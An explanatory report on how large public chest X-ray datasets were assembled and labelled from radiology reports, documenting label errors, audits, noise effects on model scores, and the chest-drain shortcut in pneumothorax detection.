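# Data quality and bias in public chest imaging datasets, and the case for review before release

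## How public chest imaging datasets are made and used

A public chest imaging dataset is a collection of chest X-rays that researchers outside the hospital can download. Each image has one or more labels, which are findings or diagnoses such as pneumonia or a broken rib. Research groups use most of the images to train a model, a program that learns to predict the label from the image, and test it on the rest. These datasets were small until 2017, when *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) introduced one with 108,948 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The largest public set before it, according to the paper, had 7,470 images. Three datasets larger than the NIH one followed by the end of 2019. Much of the research on AI for chest imaging is still based on these large public datasets, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial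 Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025).

### From the hospital to the download

The process is easiest to follow for MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, because its makers documented nearly every step. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe it in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*.

When a patient comes to the emergency department short of breath, staff take one X-ray from the front and usually another from the side, or wheel a portable machine to the bed if the patient cannot stand. The machine saves each image as a DICOM file, the standard clinical format, which stores the picture with details of the scanner and the examination. Some machines also print text into the picture itself, such as the orientation, the time and sometimes the patient's name. A radiologist opens the images beside earlier ones, with a short note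 on why the doctor ordered them, and dictates a report. Most reports end in an "impression", a few lines on what matters most.

That report is a message to another doctor, which limits its use as a source of labels. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), who built a similar dataset in Spain, point out in *PadChest* that radiologists do not routinely mention pacemakers, catheters or old bone changes. Whether they do depends on the clinical question, the department that asked it and the radiologist's workload.

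To build the dataset, Johnson and colleagues searched the hospital's records for everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all of those patients' chest X-rays from the same years. US privacy law required them to remove identifying details. They replaced patient numbers in the file headers with random ones and shifted each patient's dates by a fixed amount into the 2100s or later, which keeps that patient's scans in order. They ran text-recognition software on the images and blacked out anything that looked like a name or a date. They replaced identifying words in the reports with underscores. Two people then looked at each of 6,900 images, and the team found no identifying details left. In the 2,238 reports they checked, the de-identification software had missed eight of 9,778 identifying words.

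DICOM files are awkward for people outside radiology, so the team also made a simpler version. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes it. The team rescaled each image to 256 grey levels, spread those levels so that each occurs about equally often (this raises the contrast), and saved the result as a JPEG, a format that discards some detail to save space. Such changes before release are called preprocessing, and every team did it in its own way. The NIH team resized its images from typically about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. The Spanish team kept full resolution, and its files take up a terabyte.

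The images still lack labels at this point. Labelling them takes medical training, so the online crowd workers who label everyday photographs cannot do it, and the teams turned to the written reports. A label that software extracts from a report, without anyone looking at the image again, is a report-mined label. For MIMIC-CXR-JPG the team ran two such programs. One of them came from Stanford, where Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, had written it for their own dataset. It works in three steps:

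1. It searches the report for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled.
2. It sorts each mention into positive, negative or uncertain, using rules about the grammar of the sentence. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) comes out as uncertain, where a cruder rule would see "exclude" and mark it negative.
3. It merges all mentions of a finding into one label. Any positive mention makes the label positive; failing that, any uncertain mention makes it uncertain; failing that, any negative mention makes it negative. A finding that the report never mentions gets a blank.

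In one Stanford report, the radiologist described old rib fractures and a diffuse pattern that can accompany an unusual infection or chronic scarring, but found no consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). The program marked lung opacity and fracture as positive, pneumonia as uncertain and consolidation as negative. It left atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, blank.

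Blanks are far more common than this example suggests. Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2021), in *Structured dataset documentation*, counted the labels of Stanford's training images and found that 87.6% had a report that did not mention pneumonia, while only 1.3% had one that ruled it out. Irvin and colleagues' table of label frequencies counts unmentioned cases as negative, so a "negative" in such a table mostly means that the radiologist did not mention the condition.

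Dataset creators then release the images on terms that vary considerably. Under the current terms of *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024), users must take a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement promising not to share the data or try to identify anyone, and to publish their code with any paper. BIMCV's *PADCHEST Dataset Research Use Agreement* also forbids identifying patients. NIH put its images on a file-sharing site for anyone to download.

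Researchers who download the data train a model on one part and test it on another. Each patient's images have to stay in the same part. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) warn in *Copycats* that a model tested on patients from its training data may recognise the person and not the disease. The risk is real in these collections, since 315 patients in the Stanford training set have more than 30 images each. The NIH team's published split for its 14-label version puts about 70% of the data into training, 10% into validation (used to tune the model) and 20% into testing, with no patient in more than one part.

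### The four large datasets

| Dataset | Source | Years | Images | Patients | How the labels arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Text-mining software; 14 findings |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | Rule-based software; 14 observations, with an "uncertain" value; radiologists labelled the validation and test images |
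| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | Released with the reports; two rule-based programs supplied 14 labels for the JPEG version |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante | 2009–2017 | 160,868 | 67,625 | Physicians labelled a quarter of the reports, a neural network the rest; 193 findings and diagnoses |

Papers that use these datasets do not always repeat their figures correctly. ChestX-ray14 is the enlarged version of Wang and colleagues' original dataset, which had eight labels and 32,717 patients. The newer version has the lower patient count, which is the one given in the papers on the other datasets. The PadChest paper gives 168,861 images in one place and 160,868 in its table of the final labelled set. Its abstract says that physicians labelled 27% of the reports, but its counts (27,593 of 109,931) work out to 25%. Rafferty and Rajan call MIMIC-CXR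 intensive-care data, but its makers say it covers people who came through the emergency department, some of whom will have gone on to intensive care.

The teams also disagreed about what a label can mean. Bustos and colleagues separate findings from diagnoses. A radiologist can assert a finding from the image alone, while a diagnosis such as pneumonia also depends on symptoms and laboratory tests. CheXpert puts pneumonia in the same list as fracture, though Irvin and colleagues acknowledge that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis.

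### Terms and measures

Label noise means errors in a dataset's labels. Rafferty and Rajan show a MIMIC-CXR report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the labelling software recorded pneumonia as present.

A confounder is something that is linked to both the image and the label and makes an unrelated feature look predictive. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a dataset that mixes scans from a general hospital and a cancer clinic. The clinic's patients are sicker, and its scanner leaves a faint signature on every image. The confounder here is the site where the scan was taken. If a model predicts severe disease from the scanner's signature, it is using a shortcut, a feature other than the disease that happens to predict the label.

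Selection bias arises when the patients in a dataset do not represent the patients a model is meant for. Patients at the NIH Clinical Center enrol in clinical trials, and NIH (2017) said that many patients in its dataset had advanced lung disease. A model trained on this dataset may do worse on people who see a family doctor about a cough.

An internal test uses held-out images from the same source as the training data, and an external test uses images from another source. For a model trained on Stanford's images, a test on other Stanford patients is internal and a test on the Alicante images is external. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of model on each of the four datasets, tested them across all four, and found that they performed substantially worse on the external tests.

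Most papers report results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. On ChestX-ray14, Wang and colleagues' best model reached 0.81 for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and 0.66 for pneumonia. The pneumonia result means that the model scores a random image labelled with pneumonia above a random one without the label about two times in three.

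Decisions about labels affect a model's AUROC. Irvin and colleagues tried several ways of handling uncertain labels in training. For atelectasis, the AUROC was 0.86 when they counted uncertain cases as positive and 0.81 when they counted them as negative. For consolidation, it was 0.90 when they counted uncertain cases as positive and 0.93 when they counted them as negative. The comparison used 200 examinations and the margins of error overlap, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

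AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a clinic needs a yes-or-no answer for each patient, so someone has to choose a threshold score. Three other measures describe how the model performs at that threshold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a model flags 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 who do not have it.

- Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the model detects: 45 of 50, or 90%.
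- Specificity is the share of true negatives that it correctly clears: 855 of 950, also 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that really are positive: 45 of 140, or 32%.

The last figure depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, a positive predictive value of 8%. Papers on labelling software often combine two of these measures in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value:

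F1 = 2 × (sensitivity × positive predictive value) ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

For the model with 50 true cases it comes to 0.47.

### The claim about release without review

Pre-release review here means that qualified people check a dataset's images, labels and documentation before the public can download it. The four large datasets had some review of this kind, but it was uneven, and privacy got the most systematic attention. NIH's announcement, for example, describes its screening for personal information as rigorous and mentions no other screening.

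The teams checked their labels on samples. Wang and colleagues' annotators marked up 900 reports, the Stanford radiologists 1,000, and a single radiologist 687 for MIMIC-CXR-JPG. The PadChest team tested its neural network on 500 sentences. These checks compare the label with the report, so they can catch software that misreads a sentence but not a report that leaves something out. Only Stanford's validation and test sets, of 200 and 500 examinations, have labels from several radiologists who looked at the images. Some repositories check more thoroughly. At The Cancer Imaging Archive, for example, experts curate every collection and check its quality, according to *Navigating the unseen peril*.

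The claim that releasing datasets without review is harmful has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that it does net harm, meaning that medicine and research would be better off if the unreviewed datasets had not come out in that form. The weak version is that it does avoidable harm, meaning that a check beforehand would have prevented real damage without too great a burden, even if the release did more good than harm overall.

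The weak version can be true even if the strong one is false, and the two need different evidence. Supporting the weak version only requires finding errors that a competent reviewer would have caught and showing that they did damage before anyone corrected them. The strong version requires a tally of everything that followed from release, good and bad, and a view of what researchers would have done otherwise. They might have waited for better data or worked on private collections that no outsider could inspect.

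Faults in a public dataset could cause several kinds of harm. Research groups may spend months on results that reflect a fault in the data. A model may score well on a benchmark, a shared test for comparing models, by reproducing the labelling software's mistakes. A hospital may adopt a tool that did well on a public dataset but misses disease in the hospital's own patients. Errors may also disproportionately affect people the dataset covers poorly, such as children or a minority group.

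Public datasets let research groups repeat and compare each other's results on the same images, which Johnson and colleagues give as a main reason for releasing MIMIC-CXR. Outsiders can also look for faults in the data. Rafferty and Rajan could ask two radiologists to check labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert because they had access to both datasets. Universities without a large hospital archive can also take part in the research. NIH hoped that releasing its dataset would eventually help patients in developing countries who have no radiologist to read their X-rays. Johnson and colleagues cite the shortage in Rwanda, which had 11 radiologists for 12 million people in 2015.

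## ChestX-ray14: disease labels taken from written reports

The labels in ChestX-ray14 come from software that read the radiologists' reports. NIH released the images and the labels but not the reports, so an outsider who doubts a label can only check it against the X-ray.

### How the software reads a report

Wang and colleagues started with a list of diseases. Their software then put each report through four steps:

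1. It selected the "Findings" and "Impression" sections, or took the whole report if it had neither.
2. Two existing programs searched this text for diseases. One had learned from examples to recognise disease names, and the other looked words up in a medical vocabulary. The team merged their results so as to miss as little as possible.
3. The software discarded every mention that the radiologist had ruled out or expressed doubt about. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", a plain text search for "clear of" can catch the first disease and overlook the other two. Wang and colleagues' rule follows the grammar of the sentence to all three.
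4. The remaining diseases became the image's labels. If none remained, the image counted as normal.

The third step matters a lot because radiologists spend much of a report on what they did not see. *NegBio* (2017), the paper on the software behind this step, gives results for Open-i, a smaller collection from Indiana that human annotators had labelled. When the software counted every mention of a disease as a finding, only 13.8% of its positives were correct. An older filter for negation raised that to 77.2%, and the grammar rules raised it to 89.8%.

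### Misread reports

Wang and colleagues' own paper includes a sample image that the software labelled with a finding its report ruled out. The report describes a nodule and adds that "the lungs are clear without infiltrate or effusion". The software correctly left out effusion, but it labelled the image with infiltration (a loose term for a hazy area in the lung) as well as nodule. Another sample image is labelled pneumonia, although the word does not occur in its report, which describes infiltrates and consolidation.

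Irvin and colleagues ran the NIH software on 1,000 Stanford reports. Its F1 score for recognising ruled-out findings was 0.53 for atelectasis and zero for cardiomegaly. Its F1 score for recognising doubtful findings was 0.25 for pneumonia and 0.17 for pneumothorax. Their own rules scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on the same four tests, but the comparison favoured those rules because the team had developed them on other Stanford reports.

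Such rules can fail on small differences in wording. *CheXbert* (2020), which introduced a successor based on a language model, gives the example of a report that begins "Heart is mildly enlarged". The Stanford rules missed the enlarged heart because they searched for "the heart" or "heart size", not "heart" alone. According to *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025), rules also recognise doubt only when it is marked by a word such as "possibly", so they often miss doubt that a radiologist implies.

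Radiologists often express doubt in these reports. In Stanford's training set, 15,658 examinations have an uncertain pneumonia label and 4,576 have a positive one. For consolidation, the figures are 23,976 and 12,730. Irvin and colleagues found that radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", and that the experts who looked at the images often judged such cases to be atelectasis. The NIH software discards both mentions, so an image that shows atelectasis can end up without the label.

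### What the reports leave out

Some errors would remain even if the software interpreted every sentence correctly. For *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019), one group of radiologists looked at 1,000 chest X-ray examinations without the reports, and another group read the reports without the images. The first group found 121 enlarged hearts, but the second found only 11% of these in the reports, along with 43% of the medical devices and other foreign objects. The second group found more cases of consolidation than the first, 257 compared with 143. Most of the disagreement came from findings that the reporting radiologist had no reason to mention, including anything unchanged since the last X-ray.

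Stanford's 500 test examinations allow a similar comparison, because one radiologist had labelled the reports and five others the images. Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, measured the agreement between the two with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The average was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how they counted uncertain labels. They then asked a radiologist to explain the differences:

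- **Earlier examinations.** A report of "decreased pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) compares the image with a previous one. Someone who sees only the new image may find nothing. In 65 examinations the report had a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) that the image readers did not find, and in 49 it had oedema that they did not find.
- **The clinical setting.** Intensive-care patients have X-rays in quick succession, and radiologists often leave an enlarged heart out of the report unless it has changed. In 101 examinations the image readers saw an enlarged heart and the report label was negative.
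- **Clinical history.** A radiologist who knows the patient's history may report a condition that someone looking only at the image would not see.
- **Mistakes.** One report failed to mention an effusion that was there.

The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. The radiologist who labelled the reports saw only the impression section, while the NIH software also used the findings section. The largest disagreement, over a widened central chest in 223 examinations, probably arose from an instruction to mark only the most specific condition in a report. But a radiologist misunderstanding the reports cannot explain much of the remaining disagreement.

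Reports are a more reliable source of labels for some other kinds of scan. *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020) uses more than 5,000 reports of brain MRI scans and concludes that scans can be sorted into normal and abnormal very accurately from the report alone. For Olatunji and colleagues' chest X-rays, the F1 score for the same task was only 0.69.

### Oakden-Rayner's review of the images

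In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) compared the ChestX-ray14 labels with the images. He first looked through about 100 images per label to see what problems to expect. He then drew a new random sample of 50 per label and checked whether each image showed the labelled disease. The paper gives the total for this sample as 700 images, but 15 groups of 50, including the normal images, make 750.

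He judged every image by a permissive rule, which accepted a label if the image could plausibly support it, and by a clinical rule, which was closer to what a radiologist would report. The table compares his results with two earlier checks in which Wang and colleagues tested the software's output against reports.

| Label | Software against Open-i reports | Software against NIH reports | Label against image, permissive | Label against image, clinical |
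|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 99% | 97% | 80% | 50% |
| Cardiomegaly | 100% | 97% | 70% | 52% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 95% | 74% | 70% |
| Infiltration | 74% | 96% | 66% | 36% |
| Mass | 75% | 93% | 64% | 46% |
| Nodule | 96% | 85% | 76% | 64% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 89% | 60% | 50% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| Consolidation | – | 95% | 80% | 66% |
| Oedema | – | 97% | 76% | 40% |
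| Emphysema | – | 100% | 14% | 10% |
| Fibrosis | – | 92% | 46% | 26% |
| Pleural thickening | – | 98% | 84% | 52% |
| Hernia | – | 100% | 94% | 78% |
| Normal | 87% | – | 76% | 62% |

*All figures are positive predictive values.*

Oakden-Rayner writes that the values were mostly 10 to 30 percentage points below the documented ones, meaning those in the Open-i column. Under the permissive rule, six of the nine labels with a documented figure fell short by that much. Infiltration and pneumonia fell short by less than 10 points, and pneumothorax matched its figure, though most images with that label show a chest drain. Under the clinical rule, the gap reaches 49 points for atelectasis.

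The documented figures measure how accurately the software read reports from Indiana. It did even better on NIH's own reports, with an overall positive predictive value of 94%. Its labels therefore matched the reports fairly well, but were much less accurate as descriptions of the images.

Emphysema is the clearest case. The word usually means damaged, over-inflated lungs, but "subcutaneous emphysema" is air trapped under the skin. Oakden-Rayner found that 86% of the images labeled "emphysema" showed air under the skin. Wang and colleagues had checked the label against reports and found it 100% accurate, presumably because their annotators accepted the word in either sense. A radiologist who opened 50 of these images before release would almost certainly have noticed the problem, which is good evidence for the weak version of the claim about unreviewed release.

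The other figures are less certain. With 50 images per label, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. One person made all the judgements, without knowing whether the patient had a fever. The images had so few grey levels that the heart often hid whatever lay behind it. The review checked only the labels an image had, so it could not measure how often the software missed a disease, though Oakden-Rayner did notice many unlabelled hernias. Radiologists also disagree with each other. Oakden-Rayner cites a team that relabelled some of the images by eye. Against the new labels, the original ones had an F1 score of 0.29, and individual radiologists scored only 0.35 to 0.44.

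Labels that radiologists enter directly have problems too. Oakden-Rayner also checked MURA, a Stanford set of arm X-rays that radiologists marked as normal or abnormal while reading them. The radiologists marked 92% of fractures as abnormal but only 60% of worn joints, perhaps because many considered some wear normal for an older patient.

He considers the documentation a bigger problem than the labels. NIH told users to expect the labels to be more than 90% accurate, and many of those users were computer scientists with no radiologist to ask. He acknowledges that requiring a visual check might discourage teams from releasing data at all, but he thinks the check would take little work compared with building the dataset, provided that the team does it once, before release.

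### The 2025 audit of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert

Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check labels from the Boston dataset (MIMIC-CXR) and the Stanford dataset (CheXpert), both of which used Stanford's labelling software. The sample had 120 images from each dataset, 20 for each of six labels. One radiologist agreed with 52% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 59%. Each agreed with about half of the CheXpert labels.

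| Label | MIMIC-CXR, radiologists 1 and 2 | CheXpert, radiologists 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Neither dataset has a label for lung cancer, so Rafferty and Rajan used "lung lesion" instead, on a radiologist's advice. Benign nodules are also lung lesions, so part of the disagreement in that row comes from the substitution. Excluding the row raises overall agreement only to between 52% and 65%.

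The sample gave rare and common labels equal weight, so these percentages are not error rates for the whole datasets. The two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images. In most of those cases, one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the disease.

Rafferty and Rajan then checked the reports for every image on which at least one radiologist had rejected the label. The report supported the radiologist for 64 of the 70 such images in CheXpert and 61 of the 71 in MIMIC-CXR (the paper's breakdown adds up to 74). They conclude that the software misread the reports, often by overlooking a negation.

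Oakden-Rayner had attributed most of the label errors to the reports. The two explanations are compatible, since the audits covered different hospitals and software, but they call for different remedies. Better software can correct a misreading of a report, but if the report omits a finding such as an enlarged heart, someone has to look at the image.

### How small error rates distort a test

Labelling software can classify nearly every image correctly even when many of its positive labels are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. It correctly marks 80 of the 100 images as positive, but it also marks 27 (3%) of the 900 images without the disease. About a quarter of its 107 positive labels are therefore wrong.

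A perfect reader tested against these labels would flag only the 100 diseased images. Those include 80 of the 107 images labeled positive, so the reader's sensitivity would appear to be 75%, even though the 27 supposed misses are all images of healthy patients.

A model that had learned to repeat the software's mistakes would do better on this test. It would flag exactly the 107 labelled images and score 100%, but it would miss 20 of the 100 patients with the disease.

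The distortion grows as the disease becomes rarer. If 10 of the 1,000 images show the disease, the software marks 8 of them and about 30 healthy ones. Only about a fifth of its positive labels are right, and the perfect reader appears to have a sensitivity of 21%. In general, a perfect reader's apparent sensitivity equals the positive predictive value of the labels:

apparent sensitivity = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

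Many labels in ChestX-ray14 are in this range. *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues, 2019) gives the frequency of each label, from 0.2% for hernia to 17.7% for infiltration. The pneumonia label is on 1,431 images, or 1.28%. If 40% of those labels are wrong, as Oakden-Rayner's permissive count suggests, there are about 570 false labels among some 110,000 images without pneumonia. That corresponds to a specificity of 99.5%, so two in five pneumonia labels can be wrong even though the software rarely applied the label to an image without pneumonia.

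Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, ran this kind of calculation on 10,000 simulated cases. When 10% of patients had the disease and the labels had a specificity of 90%, a perfect model appeared to have a sensitivity of 53%. (The abstract gives the specificity as 95%, which would yield 69%.) When 90% of patients had the disease, false negatives in the labels made the model's specificity appear too low. The repeated random trials assumed that the model and the labeller make mistakes independently. A model trained on the same labeller's output may share the labeller's mistakes, and its score can then be too high.

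### Whether deep learning tolerates noisy labels

Errors in the test labels distort a model's score however good the model is. Deep learning is often said to tolerate label noise well, but that applies only to training labels. If the errors there are random, most images of a given kind still have the right label, and a model with enough examples learns the pattern.

Irvin and colleagues at Stanford trained a model on report-mined labels and tested it on 500 examinations that a panel of radiologists had labelled from the images. For four of the five findings tested, the model agreed with the panel at least as well as the report-mined labels did, even when every uncertain label was resolved in favour of the report-mined labels. For cardiomegaly, oedema and pleural effusion, the model also beat each of three individual radiologists. They could make these comparisons only because they had a test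 set with better labels, which NIH did not supply with ChestX-ray14.

In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* (2020), a team at Asan Medical Center in Seoul tested how wrong training labels affect a model's performance. The team had 15,783 X-rays from two Korean hospitals, each with a diagnosis that a radiologist had confirmed on a CT scan. They drew samples of the same size from ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert and trained the same type of model on each dataset to separate normal from abnormal images. They then repeated the training with between 1% and 32% of the training labels flipped at random and the test labels unchanged.

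| Training labels flipped | Fall in AUROC, Korean hospitals | Fall in AUROC, NIH | Fall in AUROC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| 2% | 0.097 | −0.020 | 0.003 |
| 4% | 0.107 | −0.041 | 0.005 |
| 8% | 0.118 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| 16% | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 32% | 0.176 | 0.111 | 0.028 |

*A negative figure means that the score rose.*

The paper reports a significant drop from 2% noise in the Korean data, and none up to 16% in the NIH and CheXpert data. The team's explanation is that the public datasets were already so noisy that a little more made no difference. Its doctors also re-read samples of the public images and agreed with between 61% and 84% of the labels. The CheXpert part of that check is shaky, because the radiologist, who read the same images twice, reportedly gave the same answer only 56% of the time. (The radiologist's two accuracy scores imply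 at least 58%, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

There are other possible explanations. The NIH and CheXpert models scored worse than the Korean one before the team added any noise, so their scores had less room to fall. On test images with corrected labels, the NIH model did not work properly at any noise level.

The test labels may also have hidden part of the damage. The Korean test set had CT-confirmed labels, while the public test sets had their original report-mined ones. If errors in the test labels are unrelated to the model's scores, they shrink every AUROC towards 0.5:

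measured AUROC − 0.5 = (share of positive labels that are right + share of negative labels that are right − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If three quarters of the positive labels and three quarters of the negative labels are correct, the multiplier is 0.5, and a real fall of 0.10 is measured as 0.05. That would explain a good part of the difference between the datasets without assuming any tolerance in the model.

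The experiment is also weak. The team appears to have trained only one model per noise level, for 20 passes through the data, and acknowledges that this was sometimes too few. It would be surprising if flipping 1% of the labels really lowered AUROC by 0.08, and the Korean model did slightly better at 32% noise than at 16%. The p-values also look wrong. The paper reports a p-value of 0.08 for a fall of 0.08 on a test set of about 3,300 images, but by the standard-error formula it cites, that fall is far larger than chance would explain. The thresholds of 2% and 16% therefore deserve little weight. The experiment does suggest that a flat performance curve on a public dataset is poor evidence that a model tolerates label noise.

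A more basic limitation is that the team flipped labels at random, whereas errors in labels mined from reports follow patterns. Images labelled emphysema mostly show air under the skin rather than the lung disease. Enlarged hearts go unlabelled more often in intensive care than elsewhere, and a sick patient's X-ray can be labelled normal if the report contains only "no change". This last error could be common in ChestX-ray14, because 45% of its images come from the 7% of patients who had more than ten examinations each. A model can learn these patterns, and a larger dataset would only reinforce them.

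In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) tested whether improving real training labels improves the models trained on them. They trained the same type of model on the same Stanford images with labels from three programs, and tested it against the radiologists' image labels. Labels from CheXbert, the language model that labels reports more accurately than the original rules, brought no improvement over the labels from those rules. The best average AUROC, weighted by how common each finding is, was 0.83 with either. Labels from VisualCheXbert, which was trained to predict from a report what an image model would find in the X-ray, raised the average to 0.87. Much of the gain came from the widened central chest, the finding that the labelling instructions had distorted. Without that finding, the unweighted average rose by only about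 0.02. The AUROC for atelectasis rose from 0.77 to 0.84, but there was no improvement for pleural effusion, which reports describe fairly reliably.

Noise in the training labels thus seems to do moderate harm, mostly to the findings that reports cover poorly. Noise in the test labels is more serious, because it prevents researchers from telling which findings are affected. It is also much easier to fix, because radiologists can label 500 test examinations but not 100,000 training images.

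### Labelling with language models

Since about 2023, large language models have been replacing hand-written rules. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) traces the development from the Stanford and NIH rules through CheXbert to systems that either use a large model directly or train a small one on its output. It introduces a set of small models that a hospital can run locally. These models mark the words in the report that support each label, so a person can check a label without reading the whole report.

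The new models correct many of the old errors. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) applied GPT-5.4 to 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public dataset of chest CT scans. The model's labels matched 96.4% of the existing ones. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the disagreements and judged the model's label correct in 72. They also reviewed 99 disagreements about enlarged lymph nodes and judged the model's label correct in 91. The 3.6% that didn't match amounts to almost 16,000 of the dataset's 439,812 labels. If the first 97 disagreements are typical, about three quarters of those labels were wrong in the public version.

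This check, too, compares labels with reports. *Med-AR* (2026) used language models to add labels to MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and tried seven models on the same reports. The models differed mostly in which synonym they chose for the same finding. The paper still warns against treating the new labels as a validated account of what the images show. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) trained models for arm X-rays on such labels. It had no human labels to train on for comparison, so it could not measure how much the label errors mattered.

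The *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), from the Radiological Society of North America, adds the missing step of checking the labels against the images. A language model extracted labels from the reports, and 17 chest radiologists from four countries compared them with the images without seeing the reports. Each examination was reviewed independently by three of the radiologists, who could agree, mostly agree or disagree with the labels. This takes far less time than labelling from scratch, and it can catch errors that arise because a report was misread or incomplete. The radiologists saw the proposed labels before judging the images, which may have made them more likely to agree.

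## Chest drains in images labelled as collapsed lung

According to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*, a pneumothorax, in which air around the lung makes it collapse, can arise spontaneously or result from injury, infection or a medical procedure. Some patients need only observation, but a severe pneumothorax can kill. A common treatment is a chest drain, a flexible plastic tube inserted through the chest wall to let the air out.

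Patients with a drain have further X-rays to check whether the lung has expanded again. If it has, the image shows the tube and little or nothing of the disease. The report may still mention the pneumothorax, since that is why the drain is there, and labelling software then marks the image as positive.

### How drains raise a model's score

When Oakden-Rayner reviewed ChestX-ray14, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, often with no other sign of a collapsed lung. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tested how this affects a model, using a public reproduction of CheXNet, a Stanford model trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without drains, and then recorded which pneumothorax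 images in the test set showed a drain. The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 for all cases, 0.94 for those with drains and 0.77 for those without.

Their term for the problem is hidden stratification: a label covers distinct groups that nobody has labelled separately, and the model does much worse on one of them. A single overall score hides the difference because it is an average. If both groups are compared with the same negative images, then

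overall AUROC = (share with drains × AUROC with drains) + (share without drains × AUROC without drains)

With drains in 80% of the positive cases, a model that merely guessed on untreated patients would still score 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.85. (The published subgroup scores would average 0.91 by this formula, not 0.87, so the share of drains in the test set may have been nearer 60%.)

The errors affect the patients who most need detection. A drain means a doctor has already found the pneumothorax, while an untreated patient may be waiting for someone to look at the X-ray. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021, *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*) measured an average wait of 90 minutes at a Munich hospital for the report on an X-ray with a pneumothorax, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one. Software could shorten the wait by moving urgent images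 to the front of the queue, but a model that relies on drains would move up patients whose doctors already know about the pneumothorax.

As with emphysema, a radiologist looking at the images before release would have caught this, and the dataset's creators could have advised users in the documentation to test treated and untreated patients separately. A check of label accuracy would not have caught it, because the pneumothorax labels were about as accurate as documented. This case again supports the weak version of the claim, at least for wasted or misleading research. The tests described here used stored images, so they do not show that any patient was harmed.

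### Whether label errors explain the gap

Wrong labels could produce a similar gap. Oakden-Rayner judged only 60% of the pneumothorax labels correct on images without drains, though that figure probably rests on about ten images. If two in five positive labels are wrong, a model with a true AUROC of 0.94 would score about 0.76, almost exactly the test result for untreated patients. The original comparison therefore could not distinguish the effect of a shortcut from that of wrong labels.

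Tests with better labels do point to a shortcut. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) ran CheXNet on images whose labels radiologists had agreed on. It scored 0.914 on cases with drains and 0.816 on those without, although only 39 of the positive images had no drain.

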